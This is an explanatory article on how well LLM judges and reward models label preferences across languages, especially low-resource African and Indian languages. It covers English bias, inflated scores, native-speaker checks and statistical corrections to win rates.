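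$$E=\text{accuracy when the right answer is in English}-\text{accuracy when it is in the target language}.$$

Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second, so $E$ is 20 points. It then picks the English answer 85% of the time in the first case and 35% in the second, or 60% overall, compared with 50% for a judge with no preference.

When the question was in English, most of the seven judges favoured English answers in most languages. When the question was in the target language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a judge model trained for multilingual use, almost always favoured the target language. Prometheus 2's preference depended on the language.

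One possible explanation is that judges favour text that is more predictable to them, which is often English. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found only a weak correlation, of around −0.3 to −0.4, between a judge's preference for an answer and how unpredictable the text was to that judge. In their analysis of M-Prometheus, the language of the answers still helped to explain its choices after they accounted for predictability, especially for low-resource languages such as Yorùbá.

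The two studies are easier to reconcile when we compare what the judges had to do:

| | Yin | Zhou, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | a good answer and its translation | a right answer and a wrong one |
| Ties allowed? | yes | no |
| Languages compared with English | Chinese | 14, including Swahili and Yorùbá |
| Judges | four inexpensive commercial models | six open models and GPT-5.1 |
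| Language of the question | not stated | English or the target language |

A judge with a slight preference for English can declare a tie in the first study, but the second forces it to choose, so the preference affects its verdict. The first task is also easier, because the judge only has to recognize that two texts mean the same thing. In the second, a judge that can't identify the correct answer has to guess, and the language may then influence its choice. Chinese is well-resourced, so the results for it are weak evidence of how an answer in Yorùbá would fare against one in English. The two studies also share no judges, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

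The results are therefore compatible, and neither supports a general rule that judges prefer English. The second study is probably the better guide for preference labels when the judge must choose between two answers that differ in both quality and language. A more decisive experiment would give the same judges both tasks, with and without ties, and vary the language of the question.

### When one answer is in the wrong language

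An English anchor is particularly risky when one of the answers is in the wrong language. Suppose the shop's chatbot produces reply A in Spanish and an English reply with the same content. The customer wrote in Spanish, so A should win. A judge that reads only the English version of the instruction has no indication that the reply should be in Spanish. It also has to choose between replies in different languages, a situation in which most of the judges in *Fairness or Fluency?* leaned towards English.

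We can add such a preference to the Bradley-Terry formula as a bonus, $\delta$, for the English answer:

$$P(\text{English answer preferred})=\sigma(r_{en}-r_{es}+\delta).$$

A judge that picks English 60% of the time when the answers are equally good gives English a bonus of about 0.41 points. If the Spanish answer is better by one point, the bonus raises the chance of a wrong label from 27% to 36%. The bonus doesn't cancel, because only one of the two answers receives it. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to treat English as a sign of quality.

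Scoring can also favour languages other than English. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave judges and reward models the same instructions and answers in 23 languages. Pairwise accuracy was generally above 90%, but scores varied by language, and the reward models gave English the lowest scores on average.

In one example, a reward model correctly ranked two answers to a question about free speech in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. This shift doesn't affect the label when both answers are in Ukrainian, but it could determine the label if one were in English. When the researchers accepted every answer above a single cut-off, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points.

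A developer can avoid relying on either tendency by checking the language of each answer before asking the judge which is better. An English instruction to the judge should name the required language, as Yang and colleagues' did. Telling the judge to ignore language is useful in an experiment on bias but wrong for labelling replies to Spanish customers.

Even an instruction in the target language doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice a problem. One part of *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), a test of judges in 18 languages, paired good answers with versions that contained words from other languages. The prompts were in the target language. GPT-4o preferred the clean answer 69.2% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 53.7%, where guessing would give 50%. A judge based on Llama 3.1 70B preferred it 97.6% of the time, so the task was feasible for models of that period.

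Automatic language checks also work less well on mixed text. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues put Hindi content inside English prompts, a standard language-identification tool classified 44% of them as English. Such a tool should easily catch a reply written entirely in English, but a reader who knows Spanish may still need to check a Spanish reply with a few English phrases.

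## Why are the labels weaker for low-resource languages?

Low-resource languages such as Igbo and Yorùbá have fewer annotators who can check a doubtful reply than Spanish does, and language models read, write and translate these languages less well. Each problem affects the labels differently, and an English anchor removes only some of these problems.

| What goes wrong | English instruction or guide | Translating the answer into English |
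|---|---|---|
| The judge misreads the instruction | helps if the English is accurate | helps, because the judge reads the instruction in English too |
| The judge misreads the answer | doesn't help | helps if the translator reads the answer better than the judge does |
| The judge overlooks unnatural language | doesn't help, and may draw attention to content instead | hides the problem |
| The judge lacks local knowledge | helps only if someone writes that knowledge down | doesn't help |
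| Both answers are bad | doesn't help | may make both look better |

Suppose the shop opens a branch in Kenya and asks its chatbot, in Swahili, to offer a customer a refund. One reply says *Tutakurudishia pesa* ("We will refund your money") and the other *Hatutakurudishia pesa* ("We will not refund your money"). The judge has an English instruction saying that the reply should offer a refund, but if it misses the prefix *ha-*, it will label both replies as offering one. A good English translation of the replies would lead to the right label here.

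Translation can hide grammatical mistakes. Swahili nouns belong to classes, and possessives and verbs must agree with them. *Agizo lako limechelewa* ("Your order is late") is correct, but the ungrammatical *Agizo yako imechelewa* has the same English translation. An English scoring guide could require correct grammar, but whoever writes it may not think to mention noun classes, which English doesn't have.

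Translation is also less reliable in these languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) gives results for several language models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. All the models did better in English, and translating from English or French into African languages was especially hard. Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English. Translation quality was much higher for Swahili than for the others, and about as low for Yorùbá as for Wolof. Recognising a topic takes much less knowledge than noticing a negative prefix, so a model can identify topics well and still be a poor judge.

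A bad translation into Yorùbá distorts the request before the chatbot answers it, and a bad translation back into English distorts what the judge reads. The Zulu texts described earlier went through both steps.

### When both answers are bad

A weak chatbot may produce two answers that are almost equally poor. The Bradley-Terry formula shows how this adds to the judge's own weakness. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in quality between the answers and $k$ the share of that difference that the judge notices. The probability of a correct label is then

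$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(k\Delta).$$

| | Judge notices the whole difference ($k=1$) | Judge notices half ($k=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers differ by 2 points | 88% | 73% |
| Answers differ by 0.5 points | 62% | 56% |

An English instruction can raise $k$ if the judge was misreading the request, but it can't raise $\Delta$. In the bottom row, even a judge that detects everything mislabels more than a third of cases. This may be one reason training on a model's own answers improved Thai much more than Bengali or Swahili in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

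### Native speakers and GPT-4 in ten Indian languages

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) observed several of these problems at once. For each of ten Indian languages, native speakers wrote 20 questions: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. They wrote the questions separately in each language instead of translating them. One Telugu question asked why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

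Between 12 and 20 chatbots answered in each language, producing 21,690 pairs of answers. Three native speakers compared each pair on a smartphone and recorded a spoken reason for their choice, and the researchers used the majority verdict. The speakers also scored 2,880 single answers for language, task quality and invented facts. GPT-4 did both tasks with similar instructions. The table breaks down the earlier kappas of 0.49 and 0.31 by type of question.

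| Questions | Pairs: among speakers | Pairs: speakers and GPT-4 | Single scores: among speakers | Single scores: speakers and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Culture | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

When comparing pairs of answers on health and finance, GPT-4 agreed with the speakers nearly as well as they agreed with each other. It did worse on cultural questions, especially when scoring answers one at a time. Translating the Telugu question into English would not have helped much, because a judge can understand the question and still not know the custom.

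Agreement also varied by language. It was very low for pairs in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, and lowest for single scores in Bengali and Odia. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers, so even a widely spoken language can have low agreement.

GPT-4's overall ranking of the chatbots was often more accurate than its individual verdicts. In Marathi, its ranking had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.82 with the speakers' ranking, although agreement on single pairs was among the worst. Each Marathi chatbot took part in about 240 comparisons, so many of the errors could cancel out. In Bengali, the ranking was weaker too, with a correlation of 0.66 from pairwise comparisons and 0.43 from single scores.

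Watts and colleagues also looked at pairs in which the speakers said both answers contained invented facts. GPT-4 still chose a winner in 87% of these pairs, compared with 53% for the speakers. The researchers found examples where GPT-4 chose one piece of gibberish over another or accepted a false claim because the answer stated it confidently. It was also worse than the speakers at detecting grammatical mistakes. Since the training record has no field for "both were bad", a developer who uses such labels will train a chatbot to imitate one of the bad answers.

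### Judges that score too generously

GPT-4 also gave higher scores than the Indian speakers. Hada, Gumma and colleagues had already found the same tendency with texts that GPT-4 wrote in nine languages, in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023). Three people rated each text, and a separate GPT-4 judge read it in the original language, with an English prompt and scoring guide. The table shows how often the three people agreed with each other, and how often GPT-4 agreed with their majority.

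| Language | Agreement among people | GPT-4's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 97% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 96% | 91% |
| French | 94% | 90% |
| Italian | 94% | 92% |
| German | 93% | 93% |
| Spanish | 91% | 89% |
| Japanese | 91% | 78% |
| Czech | 89% | 82% |
| Chinese | 89% | 83% |

Hada and colleagues recommend checking GPT-4 against native speakers, especially in low-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. Their results support this advice better for non-Latin scripts than for low-resource languages. They tested no low-resource language, and the largest gap was in Japanese, one of the best-resourced languages. Most of the ratings fell into one or two categories, which inflates raw agreement.

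*METAL* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used 1,000 summaries in ten languages, rated by native speakers. GPT-4 with detailed instructions came closest to those ratings overall, but in Bengali the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on some criteria. The models often gave incorrect reasons for their scores.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues provide better evidence that judges' generosity is linked to a language's resources. They compared identical content in 23 languages and found that the judges' average scores differed by about half a point on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew scored near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81, so languages with less text tended to get higher scores. The pattern also appeared in two newer judges, GPT-4.1 mini and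 a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B.

The researchers suspect that a judge scores more leniently in languages it handles less well. Scores tended to be higher when the text was less predictable to the model, but language still affected scores after they controlled for predictability. The risk for preference labels is at the top of the scale, where a good answer and a mediocre one can get the same score, as with Hercule.

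### The drop from English in reward models

*M-RewardBench* measures how much accuracy reward models lose outside English. It used Google Translate to translate about 2,870 English preference pairs into 23 languages, removed prompts that had translated badly or depended on English concepts, and tested 25 models. Language models prompted to act as judges lost 3% on average compared with English. Models that output only a score and models that supply a reward through DPO both lost more than 8%, and the worst lost more than 13%.

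Averages conceal large differences between languages, as these accuracy figures show:

| Model | Type | Spanish | Hindi | Hebrew | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | prompted judge | 84.7% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | score only | 79.8% | 72.9% | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | score only | 75.4% | 60.9% | 70.3% | 64.4% |
| Tülu 2 13B | DPO | 72.1% | 59.4% | 59.8% | 57.5% |

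GPT-4 Turbo performed fairly evenly across languages, while each of the smaller models had serious weaknesses, though not always in the same language. Losses also varied by type of question, with the ten best models losing an average of 6.2 points on ordinary chat but only 2.3 on reasoning. Two of them lost more than 20 points on chat, the category closest to a shop's correspondence with its customers.

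Models generally did better in languages with more data, but they also did better with the Latin and Cyrillic scripts than with others. The lowest average was for Arabic (62.8%, compared with 68.7% for Portuguese), even though Arabic isn't short of text. Resources, script and language family overlap too much for the test to separate their effects.

The translations also cause part of the drop. When the researchers replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, NLLB, accuracy fell by one to three points. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish initially agreed with the English labels on 80–87% of a sample, and on 94–98% after the researchers filtered the pairs and corrected labels. Some early disagreements arose because annotators preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Without such a check, poor translations could make a low-resource language look harder for reward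 models than it is.

### Have newer judges closed the gap?

On translated pairs, the newer models are clearly better. *CROCO* reports average accuracy on the same test of 90.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a prompted judge, and 88.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2, the English-trained reward model that scored its training answers. It gives no English scores for them, so we can't calculate the drop from English. We can, however, compare six western European languages with the average for all 23:

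| Model | Six western European languages | All 23 languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.6% | 83.5% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 91.3% | 90.8% | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 90.7% | 88.2% | 2.5 |

The newer judge is more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo, and its accuracy is slightly more even across languages. The reward model still loses some accuracy on languages from outside western Europe. But *M-RewardBench* includes no language from sub-Saharan Africa, where many of the hardest cases are.

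*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's scores with native speakers' scores on 100 samples of educational answers in ten African languages. The speakers gave higher scores on most criteria, the reverse of what Hada and colleagues found with GPT-4. The gap was large for linguistic accuracy and smaller for naturalness, and the scores diverged more in Yorùbá and Zulu. This is consistent with the evidence that judges are more generous in low-resource languages, because a judge can score Zulu answers higher than English ones and still be stricter than a Zulu speaker.

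For preference labels, the order of the answers matters more than the average score. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores with one human annotator's for 1,238 answers on four criteria. They agreed closely on one criterion, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. Kappa was only 0.26 on another because Gemini's scores were about twice as high as the annotator's, but the rank correlation was 0.88, so the two put the answers in nearly the same order.

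On the remaining two criteria, kappa was about 0.1 and the rank correlation only 0.24 to 0.28. The annotator's average score was 0.05 on both, while the judge's averages were 0.51 and 0.57. The annotator gave almost every answer the lowest mark, so the judge was giving different scores to answers that a speaker considered equally bad. These correlations cover answers to many questions, so they don't directly measure how often the judge would choose the right answer from a pair.

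Igbo was also harder to judge in a simpler task. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) used three judge models to decide whether a chatbot had complied with or refused a request to produce misinformation. The judges usually agreed with human annotators in more than 85% of cases, but agreement was notably lower in Igbo and varied more between judges.

A judge model can also be consistent but wrong. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge model marked passages in AI-generated stories in five African languages. When the researchers ran it again, its markings overlapped well with its earlier ones, with an F1 between 0.68 and 0.82. Its markings matched human ones poorly, with an F1 of 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in isiXhosa for exact matches, and 0.20 and 0.17 when partial overlaps counted. Exact passage boundaries are hard to choose, though, and people agreed with each other less than the judge agreed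 with itself.

Human labels are uncertain when there are few annotators. For *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026), two of the researchers compared 54 pairs of mathematical explanations, one by GPT-4o and the other by a smaller model trained for Swahili. They agreed on only 41% of the pairs, but they could have agreed on at most 49%, because one of them called 51% of the pairs a tie and the other never did. When both chose a winner, they chose the same one roughly five times out of six. Most of the disagreement was therefore about when to declare a tie, and clearer guidelines could reduce it.

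Annotators cited better Swahili in 12 of the 22 cases where they preferred the smaller model, but in only 10% of the cases where they preferred GPT-4o. Their usual reasons for preferring GPT-4o were clearer explanations or better reasoning. An English reference solution would have helped them judge the reasoning but not the Swahili.

Newer judges have improved a great deal on translated tests with clear answers, but it is still uncertain whether they agree better with native speakers on ordinary preferences in African languages. Most of these African studies used outdated judges, and none repeated the *PARIKSHA* comparison with a newer one.

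### Fluent answers despite a disfluent judge

A chatbot can learn to write well from a judge that doesn't. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, demonstrated this in Norwegian Bokmål, the more widely used of Norway's two written standards. They had no Norwegian examples of instructions with good answers, so they used this procedure:

1. They began with NorMistral 11B, a model that had already read a large amount of Norwegian.
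2. They trained it briefly on 1,000 English conversations so that it learned to answer instructions.
3. They translated a set of English instructions into Norwegian and had the model write eight answers to each.
4. A judge model, Mistral Nemo 12B, scored each Norwegian answer with the help of an English reference answer.
5. Reinforcement learning made the answers with above-average scores more likely.

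The model never trained on a translated answer. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of NorMistral to imitate Norwegian translations of the English answers. Five native speakers then compared 300 pairs of texts for fluency alone, which took each of them 15 to 20 hours. The new method won 67.5% of comparisons with the model trained on translations, counting ties as half a win, and 91.8% of those with Mistral Nemo, which was also the judge.

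The researchers repeated the training with other judges and measured fluency with an automatic scorer, which matched the native speakers' preference in 85.5% of clear cases.

| Judge | Judge's reading comprehension in Norwegian | Judge's own fluency | Fluency of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.6 | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.5 | 67.0 | 92.2 |
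| Mistral Large 123B | 90.0 | 83.4 | 94.2 |

Across eight judges, the correlation between the judge's fluency and the chatbot's was only 0.07, probably because the chatbot learned from its own answers, which were already fluent. A judge that can't tell fluent Norwegian from clumsy Norwegian does little harm if all eight answers are fluent.

The method therefore avoids the problem of judges that overlook unnatural language, but doesn't solve it. It needs a model that already writes the language well, and for many low-resource languages there isn't enough text to train one. It also needs a judge that can read the language. All eight judges scored between 86 and 92 on reading comprehension, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a judge that misses a negative prefix.

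The result also concerns writing answers rather than judging them. Nobody compared the judge's scores with native speakers' verdicts on the same answers, so some scores may have been wrong in ways a fluency test wouldn't reveal. Samuel and colleagues mention another study in which people rated fluency only after the answers had been translated back into English. That method would give the correct and incorrect Swahili sentences about the late order the same rating.

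### Would a related language be a better pivot than English?

A related language can preserve distinctions that English lacks. In French, the shop's reply A would say *votre commande* and reply B *ta commande*, so a judge reading the French could see which reply was formal. Bengali has three levels of politeness for "you" (*apni*, *tumi* and *tui*) and Hindi has three similar ones (*aap*, *tum* and *tu*), so a Hindi translation of a Bengali reply can show a difference that disappears in English. But a related language is less useful for finding grammatical mistakes, since a fluent translator may correct them in any language.

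Using a related language such as Hindi as the pivot instead of English also has practical drawbacks. More reference answers are available in English, and the judge may understand English better than Hindi. Some translation services go through English, so the levels of politeness may be lost before the text reaches Hindi. Yorùbá and Igbo have no close relative with nearly as many resources as Hindi or Spanish. Swahili is comparatively well-resourced, but it is only distantly related to Yorùbá and Igbo.

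Most of the evidence on other pivots is about writing or training. The PLUG experiments tested which draft language helps a model write, and *CROCO* tested prompt languages for training a chatbot.

The closest evidence on judging comes from tests of Hercule on languages outside its training. The choice of training language changed kappa by at most 0.06, but all the versions used English references and guides, so the experiment didn't test the effect of changing the anchor. None of the experiments described so far had the same judge evaluate the same answers with an English anchor and then with one in a related language. The case for using Hindi to judge Bengali therefore rests on similarities between the two languages, without a direct measurement of whether the labels improve.

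## How can the labels be checked when native annotators are few?

Whichever pivot a developer chooses for Bengali, the surest way to check the labels is to compare a sample with native speakers' choices. Researchers often skip this step. In 23 of the 33 papers in the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, researchers compared the judge with human labels or an answer key in at least one language. In two, they checked only the judge's consistency, and in eight they made no direct check.

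Three of those eight papers involved low-resource languages. In one, GPT-4o was the only judge of Nepali text, which the researchers justified by citing earlier work on how well such models handle many languages. In another, three judge models scored answers in Yorùbá, and nobody checked the scores. In the third, the researchers treated a judge's preferences as correct labels in 18 languages, including Telugu and Swahili.

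Some of the 23 papers that check their labels report a single figure without saying which languages it includes, and a pooled figure can hide poor results in one language. If a judge is right on 85% of 900 Spanish pairs and 55% of 100 Swahili pairs, its overall accuracy is 82%.

### Why a check in English isn't enough

A check in English doesn't show whether the judge can read Swahili or notice errors that can't occur in English, such as choosing wrongly between *usted* and *tú*.

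It can also lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. The survey summarises a study of chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, in which researchers compared three families of judge models with human labels. OpenAI's model was the most accurate in English, with Qwen and Llama six to eight points behind, but Qwen was the most accurate in the other European languages.

The survey recommends checking the judge model in each language, with human evaluation of at least a small subset and a confidence estimate. It also recommends documenting annotators' language skills and expertise, and treating linguistic and cultural competence as separate. Where simpler measures work as well as a judge model, it advises using them. For example, chrF, which compares short sequences of characters with a reference answer, can help catch text in the wrong language variety. The survey doesn't specify how many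 human labels are enough.

### What 100 pairs can show

Suppose a Swahili speaker labels 100 randomly chosen pairs and agrees with the judge on 66. With $\hat a$ for the observed agreement and $n$ for the number of pairs, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\hat a\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}=0.66\pm0.093.$$

The true agreement is therefore probably between 57% and 75%. If there are no ties, this is enough to rule out a judge that guesses, but not to distinguish a poor judge from a fairly good one. To get a margin of $w$, we can turn the formula round:

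$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,\hat a(1-\hat a)}{w^2}.$$

The table also gives the annotator's time at 12 minutes per pair, the average in *PRIMEAPE*.

| Margin | Pairs needed | Time for one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3 points | 100 | 20 hours |
| 5 points | 345 | 69 hours |
| 3 points | 958 | 192 hours |

These figures are for one language and assume independent pairs. If the 100 pairs come from only 20 instructions, the real margin is probably wider.

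A small sample is more useful for comparing two ways of judging, provided both label the same pairs. Suppose an English instruction gives 66 correct labels out of 100 and a Swahili instruction gives 58. If each labels a different 100 pairs, the margin of error on that 8-point difference is about 13 points. If both label the same 100 pairs and differ on only 20, the margin shrinks to about 9 points. The difference is still too small to show which instruction is better, but the comparison needs half as many native labels.

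Random samples measure rare faults poorly. If the form of address decides one pair in ten, 100 pairs will contain about ten such cases. A judge that gets seven of those ten right could have a true accuracy on such cases anywhere between about 40% and 89%. A more efficient test is to have a native speaker write 50 pairs like the shop's A and B, which differ only in the form of address. If the judge gets 45 right, the interval is about 79% to 96%. This test doesn't measure how often the form of address matters in real use.

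### How judge errors distort a win rate

Developers often use preference labels to estimate how often a new chatbot beats an old one. Let $\theta$ be the true win rate and suppose that the judge is right with probability $a$, whichever answer is better. The new chatbot gets a win when it is better and the judge is right, or when it is worse and the judge is wrong:

$$p=\theta a+(1-\theta)(1-a).$$

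If the true win rate is 70% and the judge is right 66% of the time, the apparent win rate is (0.70 × 0.66) + (0.30 × 0.34), or 56.4%. Errors of this kind move every result towards 50%.

Labelling errors can also create a false difference between languages. Suppose the new chatbot wins 70% of the time in both English and Swahili, and the judge is right 90% of the time in English but 66% in Swahili. The chatbot would then appear to win 66% of the time in English and 56.4% in Swahili, so a developer might conclude that the new training helped English speakers more.

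If we know $a$, we can recover the true rate by solving for $\theta$:

$$\theta=\frac{p+a-1}{2a-1}.$$

In the example, this gives (0.564 − 0.34)/0.32, which is 70% again. At $a=0.5$ the denominator is zero and no correction is possible, because the judge is guessing.

### When the errors favour one side

The correction above assumes that the judge is equally reliable whichever chatbot gave the better answer. But a judge may favour one chatbot's style. For example, if the old chatbot writes Spanish with English phrasing, a judge that favours such phrasing will miss many of the new chatbot's wins.

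In this invented example, the new chatbot's true win rate is 70%, and each of the three judges is right on 66% of all pairs.

| | Right when the new answer is better | Right when the old answer is better | Apparent win rate | Corrected with a single accuracy of 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 66% | 66% | 56.4% | 70% |
| Favours the new chatbot | 78% | 38% | 73.2% | 122.5% |
| Favours the old chatbot | 60% | 80% | 48.0% | 43.8% |

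The correction gives an impossible rate for the judge that favours the new chatbot. With the judge that favours the old one, the new chatbot appears to lose, and the correction makes that error worse.

The solution is to measure the two accuracies separately. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. If $q_1$ is the judge's accuracy when the new answer is better and $q_0$ its accuracy when the old one is, then

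$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

This gives 70% for all three judges. The researchers tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a tenth of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates. For all six chatbots, the correction brought the average error in the win rate close to zero, although the 95% intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide.

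### Is it better to use the human labels directly?

A developer with 100 native labels could also ignore the judge and calculate the win rate from those labels alone. The table compares the margins for a true win rate of 70%, assuming the judge favors neither side and can label as many pairs as needed.

| Method | Judge right 66% of the time | Judge right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 native labels alone | ±9 points | ±9 points |
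| Correction with $q_0$ and $q_1$ | ±29 points | ±7 points |
| Adding the average gap between native and judge labels | ±11 points | ±6 points |

With the weaker judge, the native labels work best alone. The correction divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, which is only 0.32 here, so it roughly triples any error in the estimated accuracies. A judge that is equally accurate on both sides has to be right about 87% of the time before this correction beats using the labels directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that none of the seven judge models they tried on Chatbot Arena met this threshold, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

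The method in the last row is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. If the speaker prefers the new chatbot in 70 of 100 pairs and the judge prefers it in 56, the developer adds 14 points to the judge's win rate on the full set. This works if the speaker's pairs are a random sample of that set, but can fail if they come from an older project with a different mix of answers. The correction with $q_0$ and $q_1$ can handle a different mix, as long as the judge makes each type of error at the same rate in both sets.

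That condition is hard to meet across languages. A judge's error rates in Spanish are a poor guide to its error rates in Swahili, and even within one language it may do worse on cultural questions than on health questions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) lists error rates that vary from item to item as a problem for future work.

Very small samples can make a correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels of one kind for a set of film recommendations, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 checked examples for each side of a comparison, and the interval for the corrected difference ran from about −15 to +20 points, too wide to show which side was ahead.

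The native speaker's mistakes also matter, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, the speaker is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 72% of pairs and both wrong on 2%, so they will agree on only 74%, and the judge will look less accurate than it is. The judge can also look more accurate than it is if the speaker sees its verdicts first, as happened with GPT-4's suggested tags.

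None of these methods fixes individual labels, so a developer may recover the correct win rate of 70% and still have 3,400 wrong labels in a training set of 10,000.

### A native check in three languages

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) is a good example of what a small native check can achieve. The study examined whether safety training makes chatbots less helpful in some languages than in others. GPT-5-mini compared pairs of answers from models with and without their safety training, in English and several other languages. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese then labelled about 100 of the same pairs without seeing GPT-5-mini's verdicts.

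| Language | Pairs | Agreement with the judge | Kappa | Agreement when neither chose a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 77.6% | 0.66 | 53 of 57 |
| Korean | 98 | 76.5% | 0.63 | 65 of 74 |
| Chinese | 96 | 77.1% | 0.65 | 60 of 67 |

The speakers and the judge picked opposite winners in only 20 of the 292 pairs. In the other 47 disagreements, one side called a tie. This is reasonably strong evidence that the judge is useful in these three languages.

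The samples are too small to support Yoon and colleagues' further conclusion that agreement doesn't drop outside English. The difference between English and Korean is 1.1 points, with a margin of about 12 points either way, so the judge could be noticeably worse in Korean. With one speaker per language, we also can't tell how often two Korean speakers would agree, or whether the judge or the speaker was responsible for a disagreement.

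No native speakers checked the judge in Thai, Arabic or Vietnamese. The researchers translated answers in Thai, Korean and Chinese into English and had GPT-5-mini judge them again. Across 2,700 comparisons, the average win rate changed by only 0.6 points, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.78, so some individual scores changed. Since the same model judged both versions, this check can't replace one by a native speaker. The comparisons also test how helpful an answer is, so they provide little evidence of whether the judge notices clumsy Korean.

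*Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026), a study of spoken chatbots, had the budget for native checks in eight of 23 languages. Three native speakers labelled each pair, and in one comparison their consensus matched the judge 75.6% of the time, nearly the same as in Yoon and colleagues' study. But kappa was only 0.19, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement, so the raw figure would have been misleading on its own.

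### Dividing the work between English and native judgement

If native labels are scarce, it makes sense to use them for what an English anchor can't show. *PRIMEAPE*'s separate labels for relevance and naturalness suggest that judges tend to be more reliable on some criteria than others. The survey describes a study of legal summaries in German, French and Italian in which a judge's scores correlated with lawyers' ratings at 0.27 to 0.30 on concrete points, such as the articles of law cited, but at only 0.07 on clarity and coherence.

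*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) gives more mixed evidence from Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Three native speakers and three judge models scored 100 texts. The correlation between the two groups' scores was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correctness of the language. On that last criterion, the judge models rated a small GPT-2 model slightly above the much larger YandexGPT (2.66 to 2.56 out of 5), while the speakers clearly preferred YandexGPT (3.82 to 2.33).

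The judges therefore did better on grammar than on coherence, which doesn't fit a simple split between content and form. With 100 texts, the gap between 0.33 and 0.16 could be due to chance. The judges had no English anchor and scored texts one at a time, so the study is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

With these reservations, a reasonable division of labour would be:

| Question | Who decides |
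|---|---|
| Does the answer do the task, with correct steps and sums? | Judge with an English anchor |
| Are its general facts right? | Judge with an English anchor |
| Does the advice fit local laws and customs? | Native speaker who knows the subject |
| Is the language correct and natural? | Native speaker |
| Is the form of address right? | Native speaker, even if the instruction specifies it |

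Even this may be too much work for one or two speakers, so a developer could use judge models to find the pairs that most need them:

1. A judge model with an English reference and guide chooses the answer that is better on task and facts.
2. A judge model that reads everything in the target language chooses the answer that is better on language, register and local fit.
3. A native speaker labels the pairs on which the two verdicts differ, without seeing either verdict.
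4. The speaker also labels a random sample of the pairs on which they agree.

When the judges disagree, one may be wrong, or one answer may have better content and the other better language. In the earlier example, reply D was correct but plain, while reply E offered a same-day refund in ungrammatical Spanish. The English-anchored judge might choose E and the other judge D. The developer should tell the speaker in advance how to weigh such cases. For a shop, a reply too clumsy to send should probably be ranked lower.

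Suppose the two judges agree on 800 of 1,000 pairs and are right on 85% of those. On the other 200, the English-anchored judge is right half the time. Using its labels for all 1,000 pairs would give 780 correct labels. If a native speaker correctly relabels the 200 disputed pairs, the total rises to 880, compared with about 824 if the speaker relabels 200 random pairs instead.

Both judges make the remaining 120 errors. The random sample in step 4 is used to estimate how common these shared errors are. In a sample of 100 pairs, the speaker would find about 15, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way. The developer has to keep this sample separate from the disputed pairs when estimating accuracy. Mixing them would put the English-anchored judge's accuracy at about 62% instead of 78%, because difficult pairs would be overrepresented.

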